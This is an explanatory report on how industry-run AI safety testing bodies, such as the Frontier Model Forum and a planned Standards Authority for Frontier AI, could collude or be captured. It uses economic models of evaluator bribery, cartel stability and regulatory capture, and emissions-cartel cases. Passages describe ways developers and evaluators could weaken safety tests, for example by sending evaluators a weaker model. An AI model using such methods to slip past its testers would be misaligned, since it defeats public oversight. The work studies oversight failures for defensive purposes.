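# Collusion and Capture Risks in Industry-Run AI Safety Testing Bodies

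## Who tests AI safety jointly, and what these bodies decide

AI safety testing checks whether an AI model can cause serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems, and whether it stays within the limits its developer set. The company that built the model does most of this testing itself, but the largest developers also do some of it together. They compare methods, share warnings about dangerous behaviour and run the same benchmarks, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's models. In autumn 2026 three of them were planning a body that would write safety standards for the industry and certify the auditors who check compliance.

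Rival AI companies have good reasons to test safety jointly, because tests for advanced models are expensive, few people know how to build them, and a weakness in one company's model often exists in the others. But these companies also compete for customers, and strict safety rules take time and money to follow. A testing body that they run can gradually adopt rules that favour its members over users, smaller competitors or the public. Most of the solid evidence on this problem comes from other industries, where economists and competition authorities have studied it for decades. For AI, the evidence so far consists of incentives, disputed conduct and allegations.

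### Four terms

A consortium is a body through which competing firms jointly run safety tests or benchmarks, set standards, or share information. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

A side agreement is an understanding, written or tacit, that sits beside a body's public rules and stays hidden from the people the body claims to protect. Suppose that five developers belong to a body whose rules require each of them to publish its results on a common hacking test, and that their heads of safety agree over dinner to run the test only on older models. The rulebook has not changed, and anyone who relies on it will draw the wrong conclusion. (The example is invented.)

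Collusion is coordination among firms, or between a firm and the evaluator who tests its model or audits its safety practices, that benefits them at others' expense. In one real case, several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French article on competition law and AI.

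Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions gradually shift towards the interests of the firms it oversees, and it requires no agreement. For example, a standards body might get its budget from three companies, learn nearly everything it knows about new models from their engineers, and employ reviewers who hope to work for one of those companies. It might send back a third of the safety reports it receives at first and almost none ten years later, without anyone ever having asked it to be lenient. Competition law mainly targets agreements, so capture can do as much damage as collusion without giving prosecutors a case.

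### The Frontier Model Forum and two looser arrangements

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current general-purpose models. According to its *Our mission* page, the Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business associations, and does not lobby. It identifies best practices, supports the development of standards, advances the science of AI safety and security, and helps companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyber attacks. None of these roles gives it the power to test a member's model against the member's will or to penalise a member.

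Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees and oversee it through an operating board of their representatives. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs the work. The Forum's *Membership* page listed six firms in June 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list may differ in December 2026. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks, disclose its guidelines for handling them, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum's safety efforts for at least three years.

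In their launch statement, *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds to help guide strategy. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* still referred to a global advisory board in the future tense, and the September 2026 version does not mention one. Such a board may still exist, but its role would have been to advise, not to vote. By the Forum's own description, only its members' representatives sit on the board that oversees it. This is evidence about incentives, but it does not show that the overseeing board has ever bent a decision in the members' favour. Some of what the members have paid for is also useful to others. Soon after the founding, the four companies announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research and a first technical paper on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose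 to find its weaknesses, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include chip makers, cloud companies and universities, runs shared benchmarks, including one for safety, under common rules on how members report results. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models without a joint organisation and published what they found.

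### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious proposed testing body does not exist yet. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before their release. He thought the body would need substantial funding to attract top specialists and pay for large amounts of computing power, and that the money would "likely mostly come from industry".

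Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that it is funded by its industry and writes and enforces rules for its members. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and can change or veto its acts. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Hassabis wanted something similar with US backing, either a self-regulatory organisation or a public-private partnership.

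On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead on their own, "without government oversight", and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and almost everything else in public about the plan comes from it. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the story.

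In the most detailed account, a Chinese retelling by 李 (2026) titled *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the stall resulted from public opposition by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry before the government went any further. SAFA would, in this account, support third-party testing of models before deployment, set norms for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how the laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors.

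The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Those named in 李's account include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's own testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to ETV Bharat, the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but had not yet contacted some of the others, and being listed does not commit anyone to a role. Christiano's board seat shows how small the pool of qualified people is. SAFA would have to judge OpenAI,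 and Christiano helps govern the foundation behind it. This conflict of interest is a reason to have recusal rules, but it does not suggest that anyone has behaved badly.

The working group had not settled whether SAFA would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this work, but some in the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. They would like to add tests to CAISI's, but nobody has said how the two bodies would divide the work. Membership is also undecided. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers who release their models openly, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that the companies have not set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

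No first-hand report of SAFA's launch had appeared by early December 2026, so on the public record it remains a plan. Some people in the industry told The Information that it could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers, who would have little part in writing the standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

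### The White House Accord

While the companies worked on SAFA, the government obtained promises from a wider group. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general). Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four voluntary commitments: each company should use internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to oversee those controls, have an outside party assess its safety practices, and designate an independent board committee to receive reports from the internal team and the outside party.

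The Center for AI Safety judged that these promises did not go much further than what the leading developers were already doing. The newsletter gives more weight to the statement that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Competitors who meet to agree on how they develop their products risk breaking antitrust law. This statement may give them some legal protection, though it is unknown whether a court would see it that way. The meetings could also turn the Accord, which has no staff or rulebook of its own, into something close to a consortium.

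The White House announced a timetable later, on 3 December, when administration officials met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by that day to review compliance, which is weaker than promising that it will meet. If both timetables hold, the companies will hire their first auditors before SAFA has had any real chance to accredit one.

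David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). He pointed out that new model generations now arrive within weeks of each other and that the arrangement leaves companies a great deal of freedom. The Accord does say that it may make sense over time to write its steps into law.

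### What authorities have found

No court or competition authority is known to have ruled that an AI safety body colluded, but there have been accusations. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, used the same word about the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption, according to Clubic. Gomez runs a competitor, and Sacks was giving an opinion, not an official finding.

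In September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that, according to the complaint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of the three rival developers declared their agreement the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal deal that makes their subscriptions worth less. The alleged deal is a pacing agreement, a joint commitment by developers to slow the development or release of more capable models. The court has not ruled on whether such an agreement existed. The essay and the replies were public, unlike a secret side agreement, and the alleged coordination did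 not run through a consortium.

### Six decisions

A body that oversees AI safety has to make six decisions, whatever its legal form, and a member with something to gain can try to influence any of them.

1. Who is covered. The Forum's definition of a frontier model takes in any general-purpose model that outperforms everything in wide use for at least 12 months, so the line moves as the field does. SAFA would draw a line of its own. If it draws the line high, dangerous models may escape testing; if low, small firms that had no say in the rules will have to bear their cost.

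2. Where thresholds lie. A safety threshold is a test result or capability level at which a developer must add safeguards, delay or stop. Forum members need review processes that may delay a release, but the membership criteria name no level at which they must.

3. Which tests count. Two tests for the same danger can give different answers, and a developer with a free choice will prefer the one that its model passes. Someone also has to choose the dangers. The Forum's focus on weapons and cyber attacks leaves fraud, for instance, mostly outside its joint work.

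4. Who performs the tests. It could be the developer's own staff, a rival, a paid evaluator, the body itself or a government centre such as CAISI. Under the Accord each company hires its own auditor.

5. What is published. The Accord's internal team and outside assessor both report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four commitments obliges the company to show the public anything.

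6. What follows a failure. A body might issue a warning, withdraw a certificate, impose a fine, expel the member or block the release. The Accord is voluntary, and SAFA's powers are still blank.

A weak rule in one of these six areas can undo strict rules in the other five. A body might have a demanding threshold for hacking skill, independent evaluators, full publication and heavy fines. But if the developer decides which version of its model the evaluators receive, it can send a weaker one than it sells, and the other rules will be applied to the wrong model. Members who wanted to weaken such a body would only need to quietly agree on that one point, and could keep arguing in good faith about the rest.

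## How a side agreement pays and what keeps it stable

Because no court will enforce a secret agreement to weaken a safety test, the agreement lasts only if each party gains by joining and keeps gaining by staying. Economists have worked out when such agreements last, both between an evaluator and the developer it tests and among competing developers. The analysis below is theoretical, and its payments and profits are illustrative because nobody has published real figures for AI testing.

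### Collusion between an evaluator and a developer

The usual starting point is a model in Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper whose final version appeared in 1986. It describes organisations with three levels. An agent at the bottom does the work for a principal at the top, who wants it done well but cannot see how much effort the agent makes. A supervisor in the middle sees more than the principal does and reports to the principal. Tirole's examples include foremen and workers, auditors and the companies they examine, and governments that oversee firms on behalf of voters. In AI safety testing, the public is the principal, the evaluator is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

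Tirole uses a factory to explain the problem. A worker makes parts, some of which are faulty. The owner can only see that the parts have arrived, so she hires an engineer to inspect a sample and tell her how many are bad. If she can see every payment, she can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which gives him no reason to lie, and cutting the worker's pay when the engineer finds faults.

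Suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Every fault the engineer reports costs the worker money, so the worker gains by giving him part of what he saves when faults go unreported. Both men end up better off, and the owner learns nothing from the reports. In this extreme version, she would do better not to hire the engineer. He becomes useful again if some evidence of the parts' true quality comes out later, because she can then make his pay depend on it.

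For convenience, Tirole treats the hidden payments as money, but he expects most to take other forms in practice. For instance, a developer could reward a friendly evaluator with more work.

A simple inequality, much cruder than Tirole's own mathematics, describes the evaluator's choice. Suppose that an evaluator discovers that a model has crossed a safety threshold. If it reports this, it receives a reward *r*, which may be zero. If it hides the result, the developer gains *G*, perhaps because it can launch on time. The developer would give up as much as *G* for the favour, but only a share *k* survives as a benefit to the evaluator, since a disguised favour is worth less than cash and nobody can sue over a broken promise to deliver it. With probability *p* the truth comes out and the evaluator suffers a penalty *F*. Honesty pays at least as well as hiding the result if

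*r* + *p* × *F* ≥ *k* × *G*

Suppose a clean report is worth $50 million to the developer and *k* is 0.3, so the covert benefit is worth $15 million. If the evaluator gets no reward for honesty and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is a tenth of the full penalty, which therefore has to be at least $150 million to deter collusion.

A small evaluator doesn't have $150 million to lose. If the most it can lose is $20 million, including all its future business, a 10% chance of detection creates an expected loss of only $2 million. The chance of detection would have to exceed 75% for the expected loss to exceed the bribe. For an evaluator with more to lose, a 50% chance of detection would reduce the necessary penalty to $30 million. If detection stayed at 10%, a $5 million reward for reporting the failure would reduce the necessary penalty from $150 million to $100 million. But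 an evaluator who earns money from bad news has a reason to invent some, so a reward is only safe if other people can check the evidence.

The share *k* is the hardest number to estimate. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes the losses in secret deals to the parties' attitudes to risk and finds that these losses vary with the stakes. A share that is right for a $50 million favour may therefore be wrong for a $1 billion one.

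The inequality also assumes that the evaluator already knows something worth hiding. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a case in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to look. An evaluator who never runs the hardest test has no bad result to suppress and leaves no false report for anyone to find. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Tests of advanced AI models are expensive, so the public probably can't rely on that condition.

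Tirole's evidence for the theory did not concern AI, and he admitted that part of it was casual. He relied partly on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers, and that managers had great trouble getting information from them.

Tirole expected organisations to rely on impersonal rules and to give intermediaries less discretion than their knowledge would justify. In AI testing, this would mean using a fixed threshold instead of the evaluator's judgement, even though the evaluator may know things that the threshold leaves out. He also thought that long relationships make secret coalitions easier to enforce, which would help explain why organisations hire outside consultants and why some civil servants move from post to post. In a long relationship, someone who breaks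 a secret promise loses future favours, and the threat of that loss can enforce the promise in place of a contract.

### Collusion among competitors

The same threat can keep rivals from breaking an agreement. In the earlier invented example, five developers secretly agreed to run the hacking test only on older models. Any of them could break the agreement by testing its newest model and publishing a good result, which would win over cautious customers.

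Suppose each developer earns a profit of 10 per period while all five keep the agreement. A developer that breaks it earns 16 until the others find out. The agreement then collapses, all five test their newest models, and each earns 6 per period from then on, because they all pay for testing and none stands out.

Whether breaking the agreement pays depends on how much a developer values later profits. Economists express this as a discount factor. At a factor of 0.9, a dollar of profit in the next period is worth 90 cents today. The factor is lower for a firm that needs money quickly or doubts it will still be in business.

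If the others notice at once, a developer that breaks the agreement gains 6 in one period (16 instead of 10) and loses 4 in every later period (6 instead of 10). With a discount factor *d*, all those later losses together are worth 4*d*/(1 − *d*) today. The agreement holds if they are at least as large as the gain of 6, which works out as

*d* ≥ (16 − 10) / (16 − 6) = 0.6

If the breach stays hidden for two periods, the developer collects the extra 6 twice and the losses start one period later. The condition becomes *d*² ≥ 0.6, so the discount factor must be at least about 0.775. A developer with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep the agreement if the others could see a breach at once, since it would gain 6 and lose the equivalent of 9.3. If it could hide the breach for two periods, it would break the agreement, since it would gain 10.2 and lose only 6.5.

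Other changes to the example also move the requirement:

| Change to the example (everything else stays the same) | Lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None: the others notice a breach at once | 0.60 |
| A breach stays hidden for two periods | 0.775 |
| A breach stays hidden for three periods | 0.843 |
| Outside competitors cut the profit from keeping the agreement from 10 to 8 | 0.80 |
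| A developer that breaks the agreement earns 30 instead of 16 | 0.833 |

A body that shows members each other's test plans or results before release can therefore make a bad agreement more stable. If the five developers circulate their plans a few weeks ahead, each learns early that a rival means to test its newest model. A breach that might have stayed hidden for two periods is now detected immediately, and the developer with a discount factor of 0.7 has no reason to cheat. The people who set up the exchange of plans may not have intended this. The developers also never need to state or discuss the agreement, since each can stick to it simply because it expects the others to retaliate against a breach.

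The same arithmetic applies to agreements that protect the public. A promise to hold back dangerous models until certain safeguards work is easier to keep if every developer can see that the others are keeping it. Developers also have good reasons to warn each other quickly about a dangerous flaw. Early access to a rival's results is therefore not evidence of collusion by itself, although it makes collusion easier for members who already have a reason to collude.

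If developers release new models every few weeks, the next period's profits come soon and are worth almost as much as today's, which helps hold a side agreement together. But a developer may be able to use a short lead to win customers who stay for years, which makes a breach more tempting. Competitors outside the group, such as companies that release their models openly, make an agreement less profitable and so less stable. Competition authorities also encourage members to break an agreement by offering leniency, which is immunity or a reduced fine for a cartel member that reports the cartel.

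The model only gives the conditions under which an agreement could last. Plenty of industries meet those conditions without colluding.

### Capture without an agreement

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that supervised railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to become more inclined to take the railroads' view as it got older, and to protect them from hasty and hostile laws. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), a collection of research, quotes the letter in its introduction. Olney's plan only required the railroads to leave the commission in place and use it, without bribes or a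 cartel.

The economist George Stigler turned this suspicion into a general theory in 1971. He argued that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). His article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated the two ever since. His examples were state limits on truck weights and occupational licensing. In his theory, the groups that benefit are those that have the most to gain from a rule and can easily organise politically. A developer could gain or lose a great deal from a single safety threshold, while each of its millions of users has only a small stake in it and has probably never heard of it.

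Later researchers looked more closely at how the influence works. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviews models of officials who move between government and industry, of lobbyists who persuade by supplying information, and of pressure on officials and committees. He also uses a three-level model in the tradition of Tirole's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his definition of capture as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which is broad enough to include ordinary lobbying.

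Two of the mechanisms need no conscious deal. One is a shared outlook, which James Kwak calls cultural capture in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. In his account, regulators who deal with the same companies for years start to think as the companies do and find it hard to imagine another approach. They may not notice the change.

The other is dependence on information. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and that in AI those people often work for dominant companies with an interest in the answer. Suppose a developer's engineers tell a testing body that a certain biology test is too unreliable to use. The body's reviewers cannot check this because they have no access to the data, so they adopt the test the engineers suggest instead. The engineers may be right and completely sincere. But if this happens fifty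 times, the body will see the risks of AI much as the developer does.

All these theories assume an overseer, usually a government agency, that begins with a purpose of its own. When companies sit on the governing board, as they do at the Frontier Model Forum, they do not need to capture it. They could, however, capture the staff, the outside evaluators, and the public agencies that come to rely on the body's work.

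### Research on capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about which US policy outcomes could amount to capture and how AI companies might bring them about. Wei and colleagues stressed that companies have a legitimate role in policymaking, so a company's involvement alone doesn't show capture. The interviews recorded what experts thought could happen and could not show whether it had. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates Hassabis's proposal for a standards body and the White House Accord.

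Research can also be a channel of influence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objected that an article calling for AI policy to follow scientific evidence did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but a list of affiliations cannot show whether the ties changed the article's advice.

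In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of major international AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 established patterns and compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to a University of Edinburgh summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Their catalogue helps show what to look for, but news reports are more likely to cover visible attempts at influence than hidden ones, and the attempts they cover may have failed.

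*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for one part of the theory, the fear among some scholars that companies can overwhelm regulators with technical material, which they call information capture. The study examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies, using language models to help extract and classify the sources they cited. If the fear were right, businesses should have supplied the most evidence. In comments of the same length, they supplied less than others did, and universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Many commenters cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

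Tran and colleagues conclude only that public comments *alone* do not look like a means of information capture. They counted what commenters cited but did not measure what regulators believed, and they left out reports that commenters had attached. Public comments are open to everyone, so a university can answer a company. Inside a private testing body, a developer's engineers might brief the reviewers with no critic present. The study is therefore good evidence against a sweeping claim about AI regulation, but it has little bearing on consortia.

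### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too easily. Critics often point to a company that benefits from a rule, or to an official who later joins the industry, and treat that as proof. But almost any rule benefits someone, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They apply the same caution to Olney's letter, which shows that a lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, but not whether the commission ever did what he expected.

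Once large textile firms had met a US workplace safety standard for cotton dust, they stopped asking the government to change it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms liked the standard because the cost of meeting it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard may have survived because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public supported it.

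Under their definition, regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, and show that policy shifted away from that interest towards the industry's. The evidence should also show that the industry deliberately sought the shift and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

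If a testing body raises the score at which a model counts as dangerous at hacking, a critic who alleges capture would have to explain why the old score protected the public, and a study of real attacks would have to be able to refute her explanation. She would also have to show that some models now pass that would have failed under the old score, and that this helps the members. Finally, she would need evidence such as minutes or emails in which members pushed for the change. Without such evidence she has grounds for suspicion, but the body's researchers may simply have found that the old test exaggerated the danger.

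Carpenter and Moss's standard is stricter than the broad sense of capture, which covers any steady drift towards the industry. They require deliberate effort by the firms, even when the alleged mechanism is a shared outlook. They would not say that the hypothetical standards body that gradually stopped sending back safety reports was captured, because nobody had asked it to be lenient. The reports may also have improved. Outside experts could check by grading a sample of old and new reports with the dates removed. If the new ones are no better, the public has lost protection whatever the companies intended, and intent matters only for deciding whom to blame.

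Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases because intent is hard to document, but they think false alarms are more common. They are unsure about the industry's role even in the American example they consider closest to full proof, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over entry to the airline business. Proof would be even harder to get for a private AI body. Researchers can demand records from US federal agencies under freedom-of-information law, as Tran and colleagues did to obtain unpublished comments, but that law does not cover a private association's files. A lack of proof about such a body is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

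Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they warn against treating every sign of capture as a reason to get rid of the regulator. But comparing a voluntary testing body with no oversight may be too generous, because a weak body could help AI companies hold off stronger laws. Olney wanted to keep a weak commission for the same reason.

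## Agreements not to be safer than required

A weak standard can protect companies from competition over safety as well as from lawmakers. If the law sets a minimum level of safety, a company that exceeds it can tell customers, and its rivals then have to spend money to catch up. Companies can avoid this expense by agreeing that none of them will exceed the minimum.

An agreement not to do better than required can grow out of honest technical work. Engineers from competing firms meet to solve a shared problem, such as the shape of a nozzle or the wording of a test. They describe their own designs, and each learns how much the others plan to exceed the requirement. A firm that had planned to exceed it because it feared a rival would now knows that the rival won't. An agreement can then form if someone suggests that nobody exceed the requirement, or that nobody advertise doing so. Competition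 authorities have found agreements of this kind among carmakers.

### Diesel exhaust and the size of a tank

The European emissions case involved three German car groups: Daimler, BMW, and Volkswagen, including its subsidiaries Audi and Porsche. It concerned selective catalytic reduction, a method of cleaning diesel exhaust. The illegal conduct lasted from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014, according to *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission's letter to the companies about its decision.

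Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and contribute to smog. Some diesel cars spray a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to help turn these gases into nitrogen and water. More thorough cleaning uses more AdBlue, so the car needs either a bigger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills, which annoy customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has a 16-litre tank and uses one litre per 1,000 kilometres. A full tank lasts 16,000 kilometres. If better cleaning takes 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres, the same tank lasts about 10,700. Companies that agree on the tank size and the distance between refills have therefore largely determined how clean their cars will be.

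Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* describes how the carmakers discussed the technology at regular technical meetings called the "circles of five". According to the Commission's press release, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, they agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. They also exchanged commercially sensitive information on these points. In the Commission's view, quoted by EUbusiness, this removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required ("over-fulfilment"). Each company could then do only the legal minimum without fear of losing customers to a rival's cleaner car.

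Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that the five brands had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required and that buyers lost the chance to choose less polluting cars (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*, 2021). She described the case as one of "how legitimate technical co-operation went wrong" and as the first cartel meant to restrict the use of a new technology (BusinessLIVE, *EU fines Volkswagen and BMW €875m over diesel emissions*, 2021).

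Daimler had told the Commission about the cartel and paid no fine. Volkswagen was fined €502,362,000 and BMW €372,827,000, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021). All three groups acknowledged their part and settled. Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* explains that the Commission lowered the fines because it had never before based a cartel case solely on limits to technical development, without price fixing or market division. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* puts this reduction at 20%.

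The Commission accepted the engineers' work on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, their discussion of quality standards for the fluid and their joint development of a software platform for dosing it, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021). A standard filler neck lets any driver refill at any pump, and no carmaker has to reveal or limit how well its exhaust system cleans. An agreed tank size, by contrast, restricts a feature the companies could have competed on. Both are technical specifications that the same engineers could have discussed in one meeting.

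The Commission's formal objections of April 2019 covered diesel technology from 2006 and particle filters for petrol cars, according to Wolters Kluwer. The final decision dated the start of the infringement to 2009 and dropped the petrol filter allegation for lack of evidence. The change is a reason not to treat initial charges, whether from an authority or anyone else, as findings.

The Commission's cartel decision was separate from Volkswagen's better-known emissions scandal. Volkswagen had installed defeat devices, software that recognised official tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them, so the cars exceeded the legal limit on the road. The cartel was about whether to do better than the limit, and a carmaker could have joined it while selling only cars that complied with the law. According to Reed Smith, the Commission said it had no indication that the companies had coordinated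 the use of defeat devices.

Volkswagen objected that the companies had never implemented what they discussed, so customers had suffered no harm. According to PBS's *EU fines German car makers 1 billion over emission collusion*, it said all the manufacturers had built tanks "two to three times" bigger than the ones discussed. BMW said the talks had no influence on its products. The decision does not settle this dispute, because the Commission found an infringement "by object", which means the agreement's purpose was enough and its effects did not have to be measured. The case is therefore strong evidence that competitors agreed to limit their efforts, but weak evidence about how much extra pollution resulted. Even if Volkswagen is right about the tanks, the companies could still have cleaned emissions less thoroughly than they would have without knowing each other's plans.

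### The American smog case

American carmakers had faced a similar accusation half a century earlier. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce pollution. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that month that the federal government had itself encouraged the companies to develop such devices together.

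One of the devices fed unburned petrol fumes from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10, and the companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onwards. The department claimed that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. In the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), fifteen states alleged that at least some manufacturers had been willing to install the device nationally on the 1962 models if there had been no industry-wide agreement against it. If that is true, the agreement held back companies that would otherwise have acted first. This matters more than the delay alone, since a whole industry can be late without any agreement, for instance because a part is hard to make.

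According to the states, the delay followed from a general agreement among the companies not to compete on any pollution control work. They had agreed to install new equipment only on a common date and to restrict publicity about their research. They also assessed outside inventors' patents jointly, and if an outsider licensed an invention to one company, the others were to get terms as good as the first company's. No company could then gain a lasting lead by being the first to buy a better device, and an inventor could not get better terms by making the companies bid against each other.

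Outside firms still seem to have disrupted the arrangement. Carmakers had claimed that it would be "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, but then they did it. According to Time, the Justice Department said this was because companies outside the car industry had developed similar devices.

No court tested these claims at trial. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). In October 1969, after eight months of negotiation, the parties settled the civil suit through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The companies promised to stop the conduct but refused to admit that it had happened. Dozens of states, cities and other plaintiffs then brought their own suits, but the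 number of suits adds little to the evidence. Judge Real, who handled the early ones, observed in *In re Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Equipment* (1970) that they repeated the government's conspiracy allegations "without change".

The later suits showed a limit of competition law. Twenty-two states, and some cities and counties, asked the courts to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to the millions of cars they had sold without effective ones. An appeals court refused in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Duniway, 1976). The alleged conspiracy was over, and the plaintiffs accepted that the companies were by then "competing like crazy" on pollution control. The remaining harm was air pollution, and the court held that the provision the plaintiffs relied on did not allow it to order a clean-up that served no antitrust purpose.

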